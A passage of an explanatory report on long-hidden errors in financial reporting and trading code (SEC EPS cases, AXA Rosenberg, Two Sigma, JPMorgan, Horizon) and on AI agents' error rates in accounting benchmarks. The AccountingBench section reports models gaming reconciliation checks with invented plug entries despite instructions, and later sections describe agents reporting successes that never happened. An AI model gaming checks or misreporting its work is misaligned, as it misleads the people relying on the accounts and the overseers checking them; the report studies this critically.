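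A firm can change an estimate without breaking any rule, because accounting standards often allow a range of reasonable values. Grundfest and Malenko accepted that proper accounting might produce the pattern. Yet the published version, *Quadrophobia* (2022), written with Yao Shen, found that a firm's history of avoiding fours predicts later corrections to its accounts, enforcement by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholder lawsuits. The effect was especially strong when rounding up allowed a firm to meet analysts' forecasts, and it was also stronger when executives' pay depended more on the share price. Investors did not seem to see through it.

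For any one company, the digits are weak evidence. One of the researchers' measures flags a firm that has had no 4 in its last four profitable quarters, but about 66 percent of firms would meet that test by chance (0.9⁴). Healthcare Services Group, which the SEC later charged, had rounded up in 12 of 19 quarters, according to StoneTurn's *SEC Continues Enforcement Under Its EPS Initiative*, which suggests that this pattern may have drawn the agency's attention. An honest company would have about an 18 percent chance of rounding up at least that often. The count could justify examining the company's entries, but the examination would still be needed to show whether anything was wrong.

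### What the SEC found in the entries

In July 2018, Davis Polk's *Quarterly EPS Guidance Targeted, and Quadrophobia Allegedly Investigated* (2018) discussed reports of an SEC investigation into EPS rounding. The SEC (2020) later announced the first cases from its EPS Initiative, which uses data analysis to find companies whose earnings look managed. The carpet maker Interface paid $5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that Interface had made unsupported manual adjustments, including to bonus accruals, often when its own forecasts fell short of analysts' expectations.

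The case closest to the missing fours involves Rollins, a pest control company. According to the SEC's *Atlanta-Based Pest Control Company, Former CFO Charged with Improper Earnings Management* (2022), Rollins cut its accounting reserves in two quarters, without support, by enough to round EPS up to the next penny. The company agreed to pay $8 million. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement's EPS Initiative Chalks Up Another One* reports that Gentex paid $4 million in another case after reducing a bonus accrual, and that the SEC said Gentex would otherwise have missed the forecast by one penny.

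Such cases may have become less likely since then. The SEC brought 68 percent fewer accounting and auditing actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*. In August 2026 the agency created an enforcement unit for financial reporting, according to Deloitte's *SEC Creates Financial Reporting and Accounting Unit Related to Enforcement* (2026).

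Unlike Vancouver's truncation, these adjustments do not keep adding up. If a company sets aside too little for bonuses this quarter, the shortfall reduces its profit when it pays them. Over a few years the total can be correct even though several quarters are wrong. The direction of each adjustment depends on what the company needs at the time, so a check for a constant bias could miss it.

Fulton Financial, a regional bank with $18.9 billion of assets, first adjusted its profit downwards. It owned the rights to service mortgages it had sold, and it relied on an outside expert to value those rights. It had recorded a $3 million allowance for a fall in their value. According to the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Fulton Financial Corporation* (2020), the expert's report for the end of 2016 supported removing the whole allowance, which would have raised profit. Fulton had already removed $1.7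 million, and its preliminary EPS matched the forecast. A manager asked whether the expert could re-evaluate some assumptions to lower the valuation. The expert agreed and sent a revised report a few hours later.

Fulton kept the remaining $1.3 million for two quarters and released it in mid-2017, which added a penny to earnings per share that would otherwise have fallen short. The allowance was less than a hundredth of one percent of the bank's assets and had no net effect on profit over the whole period. It also departed from the bank's stated valuation process, and Fulton did not disclose the departure. Fulton told neither its outside auditor nor the board's audit committee about the first December report. The bank paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

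In early 2017, one employee asked why the allowance was still there when the latest valuation showed a surplus of $2.8 million. The explanation for keeping it was that it largely offset another, unrelated adjustment, which is close to the reasoning behind a plug entry.

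## How have hidden errors in trading, risk and accounting code gone unnoticed for years?

Fulton's allowance was a line in the bank's accounts, so an employee could see it and ask why it was still there. Far fewer people can read the code behind a trading or risk model, and they rarely have reason to reread code that runs without trouble. Faults in such code lasted for years at the investment managers AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma and at the UK Post Office. At JPMorgan, a wrong formula lasted only about four months, but the risk model that contained it let traders enlarge a position that lost billions.

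### AXA Rosenberg's missing conversion

AXA Rosenberg used a computer model to pick its clients' shares with little human involvement. One part of the model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation, another estimated risk, and an optimiser balanced the two and recommended a portfolio. In April 2007 the firm released a new version of the risk part, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimiser. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), some risk figures reached the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert the decimals.

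The error affected common factor risks, which are risks that hit many shares at once, such as a slump in the airline industry. If the model put both the risk of such a slump and the risk specific to one airline at 4 percent, the optimiser would read the first as 0.04 and the second as 4, making the shared risk a hundredth of its proper size. It would then calculate a low risk for holding shares in twenty airlines, because the company-specific risks would partly cancel out and the shared risk would add almost nothing.

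The optimiser still recommended complete portfolios that the firm could trade. They were too concentrated in certain industries and performed poorly, but this happened during a financial crisis, and the firm told clients that market volatility was to blame. The firm's simulations before the release had not revealed the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' work. Only a small circle of trusted employees could see all of the code.

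An employee found the error in June 2009, after 26 months, when he compared the next version of the risk model with the existing one and got results he did not expect. The firm corrected its US portfolios that September and the rest by early November. The error had cost clients $216.8 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios, an average of about $357,000 each. The firm's rules required staff to tell senior management about any breakdown in risk controls that lost $25,000.

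Instead, the model's creator, Barr Rosenberg, told them to keep quiet. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) describes how Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, refused an immediate fix and said the global chief investment officer should not be told of the error. A team in London was already testing the model because clients had complained, and by August the team was close to finding the error. Employees admitted it to the team in early September. Later that month the investment committee approved the correction, although some members did not know it fixed an error. In October a director asked about the model's poor performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

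In late November an employee felt compelled to tell the chief executive. The firm did not tell the regulator until 31 March 2010, the day SEC examiners arrived, and it told clients two weeks later. In its letter, quoted by Charette in IEEE Spectrum, the firm said that common factor risks had been "significantly underrepresented".

The firm repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty, while Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. None of them admitted or denied the findings. When it announced the case against Rosenberg, the SEC (2011) linked the whole $217 million to the late disclosure. That seems too strong, since the error had been running for more than two years before anyone knew about it. The delay added to the losses, but the SEC did not say by how much. According to the SEC (2012), the two cases were the first it had brought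 over errors in a quantitative investment model. The SEC took no action against a senior executive who had urged colleagues to inform the chief executive and later cooperated.

### Two Sigma's copied forecasts

The fault at AXA Rosenberg began as an honest mistake, but US authorities allege that an employee of Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm, deliberately created a fault there.

Two Sigma used many models to predict share prices. Models that draw on similar information often make the same prediction, and adding their forecasts counts that information twice. The firm therefore used decorrelation parameters, numbers that removed the overlap between a model and the others. Suppose an existing model predicts that a share will rise by 1 percent, and a new one predicts 1.1 percent, of which 1 percentage point repeats the first forecast. With the overlap removed, the combined forecast is 1.1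 percent. Without that adjustment, it is 2.1 percent, and the firm might buy nearly twice as much of the share as it should.

Jian Wu, who built models for the firm, allegedly changed these parameters in at least fourteen live models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says the resulting models largely replicated the forecasts of other models, while Wu presented them as unique.

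A model that copies good forecasts also forecasts well, so its record would not look suspicious. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that some client funds and accounts did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have, while others did $165 million worse. Clients were at least $235 million better off overall, so anyone who looked only at total returns would have had little reason to complain. But the gains did not necessarily go to the clients who did worse, and Two Sigma repaid the $165 million.

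The firm kept the code of its live models in a secure file that only engineers could update, but it stored many of the parameters in a database that researchers and other staff could edit. Employees warned senior management about this weakness in early 2019. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions, but they could not agree on one. In January 2022, two months after the alleged tampering began, a senior engineer wrote that allowing such access was dangerous.

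Two Sigma acted only after an accident in June 2022, when an employee overwrote the parameters of several models. Staff restored them before the market opened, and the firm then allowed only certain engineers to edit parameters, on written request. Wu then filed requests, and the SEC found that he knew nobody would review them in substance. The new process recorded who wanted a change and prevented accidental edits, but it did not require anyone to work out how the change would affect the forecasts. Comparing each model's correlation with the others before and after the edit would have been a simple test.

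Two Sigma began monitoring the database in August 2023 and found the changes. In January 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2025) found that the firm had left known vulnerabilities open for more than four years and had failed to supervise Wu. It also found that the firm had made departing employees declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, which could discourage people from reporting problems.

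Wu disputed the firm's account. In a petition to a New York court, his lawyer argued that no policy covered the changes and that any loss came from "abysmally weak controls". The SEC's finding that Two Sigma lacked written policies to deal with the vulnerabilities gives some support to the first claim. But the lawyer's argument does not explain why Wu would have kept the changes secret, as prosecutors allege. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, received about $23 million in inflated pay for one year, and altered parameters again to conceal what he had done after the firm caught him.

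The indictment, announced on 11 September 2025, charges Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. He was a fugitive at the time, and the charges remain allegations.

### JPMorgan's halved changes

JPMorgan's chief investment office managed a $350 billion portfolio, which included a large holding of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. In January 2012 that holding pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits for value at risk. The breach lasted four days and ended when the bank temporarily raised its limit. The office then adopted a new model that lowered the derivatives' measured risk by 50 percent, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

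The model ran on spreadsheets, and one formula was wrong. It was meant to measure the relative change in hazard rates, which express how likely borrowers are to default, by dividing each change by the average of the old and new rates. According to the bank's own January 2013 report on the losses, the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead, which halved every result. If a rate rose from 2 to 2.2 percent, for example, the spreadsheet would have shown a relative change of 4.8 percent instead of 9.5. Value at risk is based on past movements, so understating them lowers it. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes such formula mistakes as a well-known hazard of spreadsheets.

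The error halved every change, so a chart of the changes still had the right shape, with rises and falls on the right days. To catch it, someone would have had to check the formula or compare the size of the changes with a separate calculation.

People at the bank also expected the figure to fall. Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who designed the model, pointed out that losses should have exceeded the old model's figure on about five days in a hundred but had not done so once in the previous year. If daily losses were independent, the chance of that would be about three in a million, so he had a good argument that the old model overstated risk. Yet in a paper on a nearly identical model, Hagan had predicted that his method would produce higher figures. When the new model's figures were lower, generally by about 20 percent, he did not know exactly why, because he had never fully understood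 the old model. That should have prompted an investigation, but the traders wanted the lower figure, and Hagan worked for them.

The designer of JPMorgan's value-at-risk model had never designed one before, and he told the Senate subcommittee that he felt rushed to finish it, which took about two months. He also operated the model, which depended on someone uploading trading data by hand every day, according to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. When staff found an earlier error in the model, they treated it as a one-off.

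The formula may not explain the entire 50 percent drop, even though it halved the changes, because the two models differed in other ways and Hagan's usual figure was 20 percent. The losses of at least $6.2 billion came from the derivatives. The model contributed by ending the breach, which freed the traders to add tens of billions of dollars of new positions. The losses that followed helped to expose the model's flaws, and in May the bank went back to the old model. Nothing in either investigation's account of the model suggests that anyone knew about the wrong formula and hid it.

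The traders did hide a change in how they valued their holdings, which is closer to a small error repeated in one direction. Dealers quote one price to buy a derivative and a higher price to sell it, and the office had historically valued its holdings at the midpoint. In early 2012 the traders increasingly chose more favourable prices, mostly still within the quoted range. Their manager, Ina Drew, told one of them in a recorded call in April that there might be "an extra basis point you can tweak". She later said she had thought the traders' valuations were too conservative.

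By the end of March, these pricing choices had reduced the reported losses by $512 million. JPMorgan's controller reviewed the prices and accepted them as consistent with industry practice, because most of them individually fell inside the range. The bank restated its first-quarter results that July. Checking payments one at a time misses errors below a cent in the same way that the controller's review of individual prices missed the understated losses.

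The banks on the other side of the contracts noticed the discrepancy because they also valued the derivatives, to work out how much collateral the two sides should exchange. In mid-April their disagreements with the investment office reached $690 million. Drew said disputes had never exceeded $200 million before. Morgan Stanley found that its prices agreed with those of JPMorgan's own dealing desk but differed significantly from the investment office's. In May JPMorgan ordered the office to use the midpoint and the same outside pricing service as the dealing desk, and the disputes had largely disappeared by the end of the month.

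### Horizon and the blamed branch managers

JPMorgan took other large banks' complaints seriously within weeks, but the UK Post Office spent well over a decade dismissing similar complaints from the people who ran its branches.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a branch accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded transactions at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. Subpostmasters, who were self-employed, ran most branches, and the Post Office required them to cover any shortfall.

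Horizon had many bugs. One, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop a counter terminal from receiving a message sent by another, so the branch could record the same internal cash transfer twice. Fujitsu's support staff knew of the problem for years before the company fixed it in 2006. Another bug, in 2010, affected about 60 branches. If a subpostmaster cancelled at a particular point while closing the accounts, a discrepancy disappeared from the branch's screen but remained in the Post Office's central records. The system generated an error code visible to Fujitsu but not to the branch.

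In most cases, though, reconciliation did reveal the discrepancy. A subpostmaster counted the cash and found less than Horizon's figure. The Post Office assumed that Horizon was right and that the subpostmaster had been careless or had stolen the money. That was believable for any one branch, since cash does go missing from shops. Subpostmasters could not examine the underlying data to prove otherwise, and many recall the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Some paid the shortfall themselves. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, which made the records agree and gave prosecutors evidence of false accounting.

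Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, and many others lost their savings or businesses. By mid-2025 compensation had passed £1 billion. The faults became public mainly because subpostmasters found one another, journalists published their stories, and 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon, in use for about ten years, was not remotely robust. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024.

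In July 2025 the public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data were always accurate. He also found a real possibility that at least 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Some insiders worried that wider knowledge of the 2010 bug could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases, according to a note of a meeting between the Post Office and Fujitsu.

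### What carries over to AI agents

An agent that maintains risk code or model parameters could repeat several of these faults without any bad intent. A language model, like a programmer, can easily confuse decimals with percentages, and simulations like AXA Rosenberg's may miss the error. If engineers approve one modeller's written requests without examining them, as happened at Two Sigma, they are unlikely to examine hundreds from an agent that files them all day, each with a fluent explanation.

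The faults also lasted because people had other explanations for their effects. They could attribute AXA Rosenberg's returns to market volatility, JPMorgan's lower risk figure to the old model overstating risk, and a missing £2,000 at a post office to theft. An agent asked to investigate a discrepancy can quickly produce many such explanations. The Horizon case shows the danger of accepting them without checking whether the software's own figure is correct.

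The human motives in these cases apply less well to AI agents. Rosenberg owned or controlled 21 percent of his firm and had built the model, and Wu allegedly wanted higher pay. An agent has no bonus or reputation to protect, although its instructions or training may reward it for reporting that a task is finished. The behaviour of people with money at stake is therefore a poor guide to whether agents admit their own mistakes, which has to be tested directly.

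At AXA Rosenberg, several employees knew about the error, and one of them eventually went to the chief executive. If an agent makes a mistake alone, no colleague knows about it and can report it. But a firm can keep a complete log of an agent's actions, which it could never do for a meeting where a chairman tells his staff to keep quiet. The log helps only if someone compares what the agent did with what it should have done, as Two Sigma finally did with its database.

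These faults were also much bigger than a lost fraction of a cent. AXA Rosenberg's code was wrong by a factor of 100 and JPMorgan's formula by a factor of two, but their effects were hard to tell apart from ordinary market movements. A risk figure that is 1.5 percent too low, like the one from the code that assumes 260 trading days, would be even harder to notice, though it would usually do less damage. Regulators, legislators and courts investigated these four cases because they involved large losses or ruined lives, so the cases can't show how often such small faults occur.

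## How often do AI agents make errors in financial work, and do the errors build up?

Tests measure more directly how often AI agents make errors. During 2025 and 2026, researchers and software vendors gave AI models invoices, ledgers and spreadsheets with known correct answers and counted the errors. Even models released in mid-2026 made many. Most of these tests consist of separate tasks, so an error in one cannot affect the next. AccountingBench is an exception because the models had to keep one company's books month after month.

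### A year of books at a real company

In July 2025, Penrose, a New York research group, published AccountingBench, which tested AI models on a year of records from a real subscription software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models closed the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's. Later their balances were more than 15 percent off, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025).

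Members of the Penrose team explained the details in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. Claude and Grok 4 did reasonably well for the first few months. The ledger already held eight months of transactions, so a model could look up how the company had treated a similar payment. It could also query the database and write its own tools in Python. The team let the model look up its earlier decisions and comments but cleared its context every month, so an overfull context cannot fully explain the decline.

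Errors in the ledger carried over from month to month. In the first month the opening balances were correct, which made discrepancies easier to trace. In a later month, the ledger's opening bank balance might differ from the bank statement by more than $100,000. The models then tended either to do nothing or to post the new transactions without removing duplicates, and the next month started from a worse balance. Claude also tended to abandon a tool that had failed two or three times. In a couple of early runs it fixed the fault in the code but never ran the tool again.

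Monthly reconciliation against bank statements and other outside records should have stopped the errors from growing. When the figures didn't match, Claude and Grok kept trying until they found a way past the check, sometimes by using invented or unrelated transactions as plug entries. One log contains the plan to "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Penrose had told the models not to game the checks, which helped at first, but they eventually ignored the instruction.

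Random errors alone would probably not produce a 15 percent gap. If each month added an independent error of 1 percent, the typical total after a year would be about 3.5 percent, while a steady drift of one percentage point a month would reach 12 percent. The errors therefore probably went mostly in one direction, or earlier errors caused later ones. The team's account of the opening balances supports the second explanation. However, two data points are too few to show how the error grew, and the 15 percent figure doesn't show whether the balances were too high or too low. Penrose also ran each model three times and charted only the most accurate run, so a typical run was probably less accurate.

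### Correct entries, wrong totals

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) started from the documents behind transaction records, rather than from processed records as AccountingBench did. For each invented company, a model received a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts, some of them irrelevant, along with the opening balances and a list of accounts. It had to write the journal entries, cite the documents behind each one and report the closing balance sheet.

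In one example, a manufacturer receives a British supplier's invoice worth $49,601.24 at that day's exchange rate. By the time it pays, the pound has risen and the payment costs $51,422.78. The model must record the purchase, the payment and an exchange loss of $1,821.54. If it leaves out the loss, debits still equal credits, but the ledger shows too much cash.

The benchmark has 710 such records. The documents agree in 480 of them, and the other 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as a company charging no sales tax based on an expired exemption certificate. For these 230, the correct response is to identify the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

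The researchers scored each balance sheet in two ways. They compared the model's reported figures with the correct ones, to the cent. They also replayed the model's entries, using ordinary code to apply them to the opening balances and calculate the resulting balance sheet. If the replayed balance sheet is right and the reported one is wrong, the model wrote usable entries but got the totals wrong.

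| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

For four of the six models, the two scores differ by 26 to 41 percentage points. At a real firm, accounting software would add up the entries, so the replayed score better reflects the state of the ledger. The reported score matters when an agent writes its own summary for a manager, because the total could be wrong even if every entry is right. Grok 4.3's gap is small because its balance sheets mostly agreed with its entries, but it wrote only 40 percent of the expected entries, so both were incomplete.

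On a smaller set of 143 records, 52 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount also cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing all irrelevant documents reduced it by 26. A wrong citation doesn't change the balance, but a reviewer who checks the entry against the cited invoice will find a mismatch even though the amount is right, and after enough false alarms may dismiss a real error.

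Tumpati and colleagues then told the models about the differences. Their code might report that a model had put current assets at $48,500 while its own entries implied $51,300. The code did not supply the correct figure, and the model had one chance to revise its answer. In the three models they tested this way, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

The same feedback made the models worse at noticing contradictions in the documents. Of 23 records with contradictions, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified three fewer than before, Qwen four fewer and Claude Haiku 4.5 twelve fewer. Gemini's drop could be chance, but Haiku's is too large for that. The feedback gave models that had missed a contradiction a list of differences to clear up, which pushed them towards making the numbers agree. AccountingBench's models faced similar pressure when a reconciliation failed.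 Such a check should therefore let an agent answer that the documents are wrong, and should not treat matching totals as proof of success.

All the documents are synthetic and cleaner than real paperwork, although a certified accountant reviewed the 143-record set and rejected none of the records. The researchers ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, so its score may understate the model's ability.

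### Missing, duplicated and invented transactions

Leaving aside citations, missing and extra entries far outnumbered arithmetic errors in FinBalance. Across the 480 consistent records, Gemini 3 Flash omitted 1,033 entries, added 584 extra ones, made 202 arithmetic errors and chose the wrong account 85 times. It wrote about 94 percent as many entries as it should have, so these counts imply that it missed roughly one in seven of the required entries. Recalculating the amounts in the ledger would not reveal the missing entries, because their amounts were never recorded there.

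Agents make similar errors in their own notes. Many agents keep notes in long-term memory because the full history of their work is too long for the context window. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina et al., 2026) tested such agents on long conversations in which people mentioned who had paid for what, mixed with unrelated messages. The agents had to work out who owed whom at the end. With conversations of at least 250 messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 16 percent of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 7 percent, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered none.

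The main problem was record-keeping, not calculation. The researchers examined the notes of an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper model that also scored zero. It had recorded an €18 round of drinks twice, once as "drinks" and once as "beers at the pub". If three people shared the round, the duplicate would make each of the two who hadn't paid for it owe €6 too much. The agent also merged two museum payments into one and recorded a €15 sandwich that nobody had mentioned.

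These scores are low even though the agents handled the vast majority of messages correctly, because one wrong payment usually changes the final settlement, and an answer that is €6 off counts the same as one that is €600 off. If an agent had an independent 0.7 percent chance of making a mistake on each message, about 17 percent of its 250-message ledgers would be free of errors, which is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. Telling the agent how to organise its notes helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but DeepSeek V4 Flash still got nothing right.

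A missing record can also shift all the records after it. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that matches a 20,000-line list of invoices against purchase orders, and must look up each supplier's terms and post an adjustment. If the agent loses its place, it may apply every later decision to the wrong record. Thousands of suppliers could then have the wrong balance, while the total of the adjustments is almost right because most of the amounts are still included.

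An agent may notice a mistake and still not fix it. In one *SaaS-Bench* (2026) task, an agent had to approve an expense claim in one program and create the bill and payment in another. It recognised an error, tried to correct it and moved on without checking whether the correction had worked. Agents in that benchmark passed 23 to 44 percent of intermediate checks but completed fewer than 4 percent of whole tasks.

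### Spreadsheets, pricing and trading

*Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 172 spreadsheet tasks, many of them from the files and emails of Enron, the energy trading company that collapsed in 2001. Of the 172 tasks, 35 concerned trading and risk management and 15 concerned pricing and valuation. Human reviewers passed 38.4 percent of GPT-5.1 Pro's work and 25 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

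GPT-5.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 48.6 percent on jobs with one task to 33.3 percent on jobs with three and 5.6 percent on jobs with four or more. The researchers attribute this to errors accumulating across steps, which the figures only partly support. If each task failed independently at the single-task rate, about 11 percent of three-task jobs would pass, rather than 33 percent. Only 18 jobs had four or more tasks, and most of those also required web searches, so length may not be the only reason for their low pass rate.

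*Finch* also reports that agents sometimes replaced a formula with its current value. The sheet still shows the right number at first, and human graders missed cases that an automatic comparison of the files caught. Suppose a spreadsheet calculates a month's interest on a $10 million loan at 5 percent, and an agent replaces the formula with the result, $41,667. If the rate later rises to 5.25 percent, the correct figure becomes $43,750, but the sheet still shows $41,667, which is $2,083 too low every month until someone checks the cell.

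One column in a pricing sheet from the Enron files has a heading that suggests a daily exposure to gas prices, but the formula underneath reflects a 55-day payment period. A model that relies on the heading may misuse the column in every later calculation. Small layout mistakes, such as choosing a range one row off, also spread when an agent applies the same code to many sheets.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) lists errors that language models make when they analyse shares. They mix figures from periods that are not comparable, miscalculate weighted averages and reuse old values from earlier answers. Some acknowledge a mistake and then keep using the wrong value. An old price can make a valuation too high or too low, depending on how the market has moved since. An agent that places orders could make further errors, such as sending an order twice, which a test of share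 analysis cannot measure.

None of these benchmarks measures errors in live ledgers or trading either. Real documents are messier than test documents, which should make errors more common, but staff and existing controls may catch some of them. The test scores therefore can't be converted into an error rate for a working bank.

### Newer models

Every model named so far is older than the strongest ones available in December 2026. The AccountingBench results are more than a year old, and GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 also date from 2025. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in July 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though newer versions have since overtaken them. The company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells accounting agents.

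Accountants wrote 160 month-end tasks for ten invented companies, with a list of criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5 percent of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but no model solved more than 2.6 percent of them on all eight attempts. Mercor chose tasks on which earlier models had scored badly, so agents would probably do better on ordinary bookkeeping. Asking a colleague questions might also have prevented some of the errors, but the tasks did not allow it.

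The researchers classified 74 failures of the three best models and found that none involved operating the software. Most were reasoning failures, and in seven cases a model worked out a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes how a model might find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final journal entry.

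In a sample task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of its clients. The account for these costs and its supporting ledger both showed zero, so the model reported that the ledger needed no correction. But the firm had booked $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in that account. The two records agreed because both omitted these fees. The model had found the relevant bills but had not opened the document that showed how to treat them.

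Scores on easier tests are higher. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*, a page by an accounting software vendor, puts Grok 4.5 at 84.2 percent and Claude Fable 5 at 83.2 percent. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-5.4 led an earlier round of the vendor's test with about 77 percent, while the much older GPT-4 scored 19.8 percent. The two rounds aren't directly comparable, because the vendor probably changed the test or its settings between them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6 percent in the earlier round and 80.2 percent in the later one, and a model under the same name is unlikely to have improved that much.

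Progress also varies by type of error. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, compared 12 Claude and GPT agents with eight agents on weaker models. The stronger group made fewer calculation errors overall. Of its faulty attempts, 85 percent came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement and 13 percent from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet, compared with 52 and 47 percent for the weaker group. The stronger agents made far fewer construction errors but misread instructions at least as often.

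A small error can be hard to notice when an agent misreads a task but makes no mistakes in carrying out its misreading. The formulas work and the totals agree, so a reviewer may see no reason to be suspicious.

### Direction and volume

No study described here measured whether the amounts agents got wrong were too high or too low on average. The benchmarks mostly mark answers as right or wrong. FinBalance, for example, fails a balance sheet whether it is off by two cents or by $20,000. Predicting how much money a year of postings would lose requires the average error per posting, which these tests don't provide.

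Evidence on how errors build up is also limited. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) notes that most studies report a single success rate for a fixed set of tasks and rarely relate it to task length. The paper partly fills this gap by measuring compounding, but it measures task success rather than amounts of money. AccountingBench comes closest to measuring financial drift, but it covers only one company.

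Individual examples show that some errors would lean one way. In AccountingBench, Claude booked a hosting bill as a software subscription instead of a direct cost of sales. This doesn't affect profit, but it makes the company's gross margin look too high, and the error could recur because hosting bills usually arrive every month. In *MBABench-2.0*, some agents used simple interest although the instructions asked for the Canadian compound method. Canadian mortgages typically compound twice a year, so a $100,000 debt at 6 percent would accumulate $34,392 of interest over five years if the borrower made no payments. Simple interest gives $30,000, and the error always favours the borrower.

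Omissions can also bias accounts in one direction. In FinBalance, Gemini 3 Flash left out 449 more entries than it wrongly added. If an agent did the same while handling only supplier bills, costs would tend to be too low and profit too high, while with only customer invoices, profit would tend to be too low. If an agent handled both, profit might show little bias, but the accounts would still misstate what the company owed and was owed.

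A model may repeat a classification error because it follows the same misleading clue each time. An Uber ride can be a travel expense for one company and a direct cost of serving customers for another, and the treatment may depend on which account paid for it. A model that looks only at the merchant's name will make the same mistake on every ride. Public Accountant reports that Digits, which sells automated accounting, tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions and found that none classified more than 70 percent correctly. Digits says its own system did better, but it has a commercial interest in that result.

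Different models can also make the same error. In one APEX-Accounting task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted the same kind of incorrect cost variance, which they took from the same source. The two models come from different companies, so using a second vendor's model doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Better models will probably make fewer mistakes per entry, but firms are also likely to give them more entries. Accountants who use generative AI already support more clients and close the books faster, Murray (2025) reports, citing a study by Stanford and MIT researchers. They closed the month's books 7.5 days sooner on average, according to Public Accountant, and quality did not fall. This suggests that more volume need not mean worse accounts, but those accountants remained involved and spent some of the time they saved checking quality.

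The result could be different if the volume grows and the number of reviewers doesn't. Suppose staff can review 500 entries a day and catch every error they look at. An older agent posts 1,000 entries a day and gets 2 percent wrong, so on average 10 of its 20 errors escape review. A better agent gets only 0.5 percent wrong, so the bank lets it post 20,000 entries a day. It makes 100 errors, and on average the staff catch two or three of them. The error rate falls by three-quarters, but nearly ten times as many errors escape review. If each missed error costs customers $5, their daily loss rises from $50 to almost $490.

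## Do AI agents report their own errors and departures from instructions?

The staff who catch two or three of the better agent's 100 daily errors could catch many more if the agent marked the entries it had doubts about. It would have to notice an error and then report it, and researchers have found agents failing at both steps. They have also found agents reporting successes that never happened, as when AccountingBench's models invented transactions to get past a reconciliation.

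### Errors that nobody hides

An error can go unflagged without any deceit. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. In each, something was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures went unflagged for between 13 hours and 60 days.

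In one incident, a malformed character in some scraped text made a request fail. A logging fault then saved the error messages where a language model was meant to find research notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

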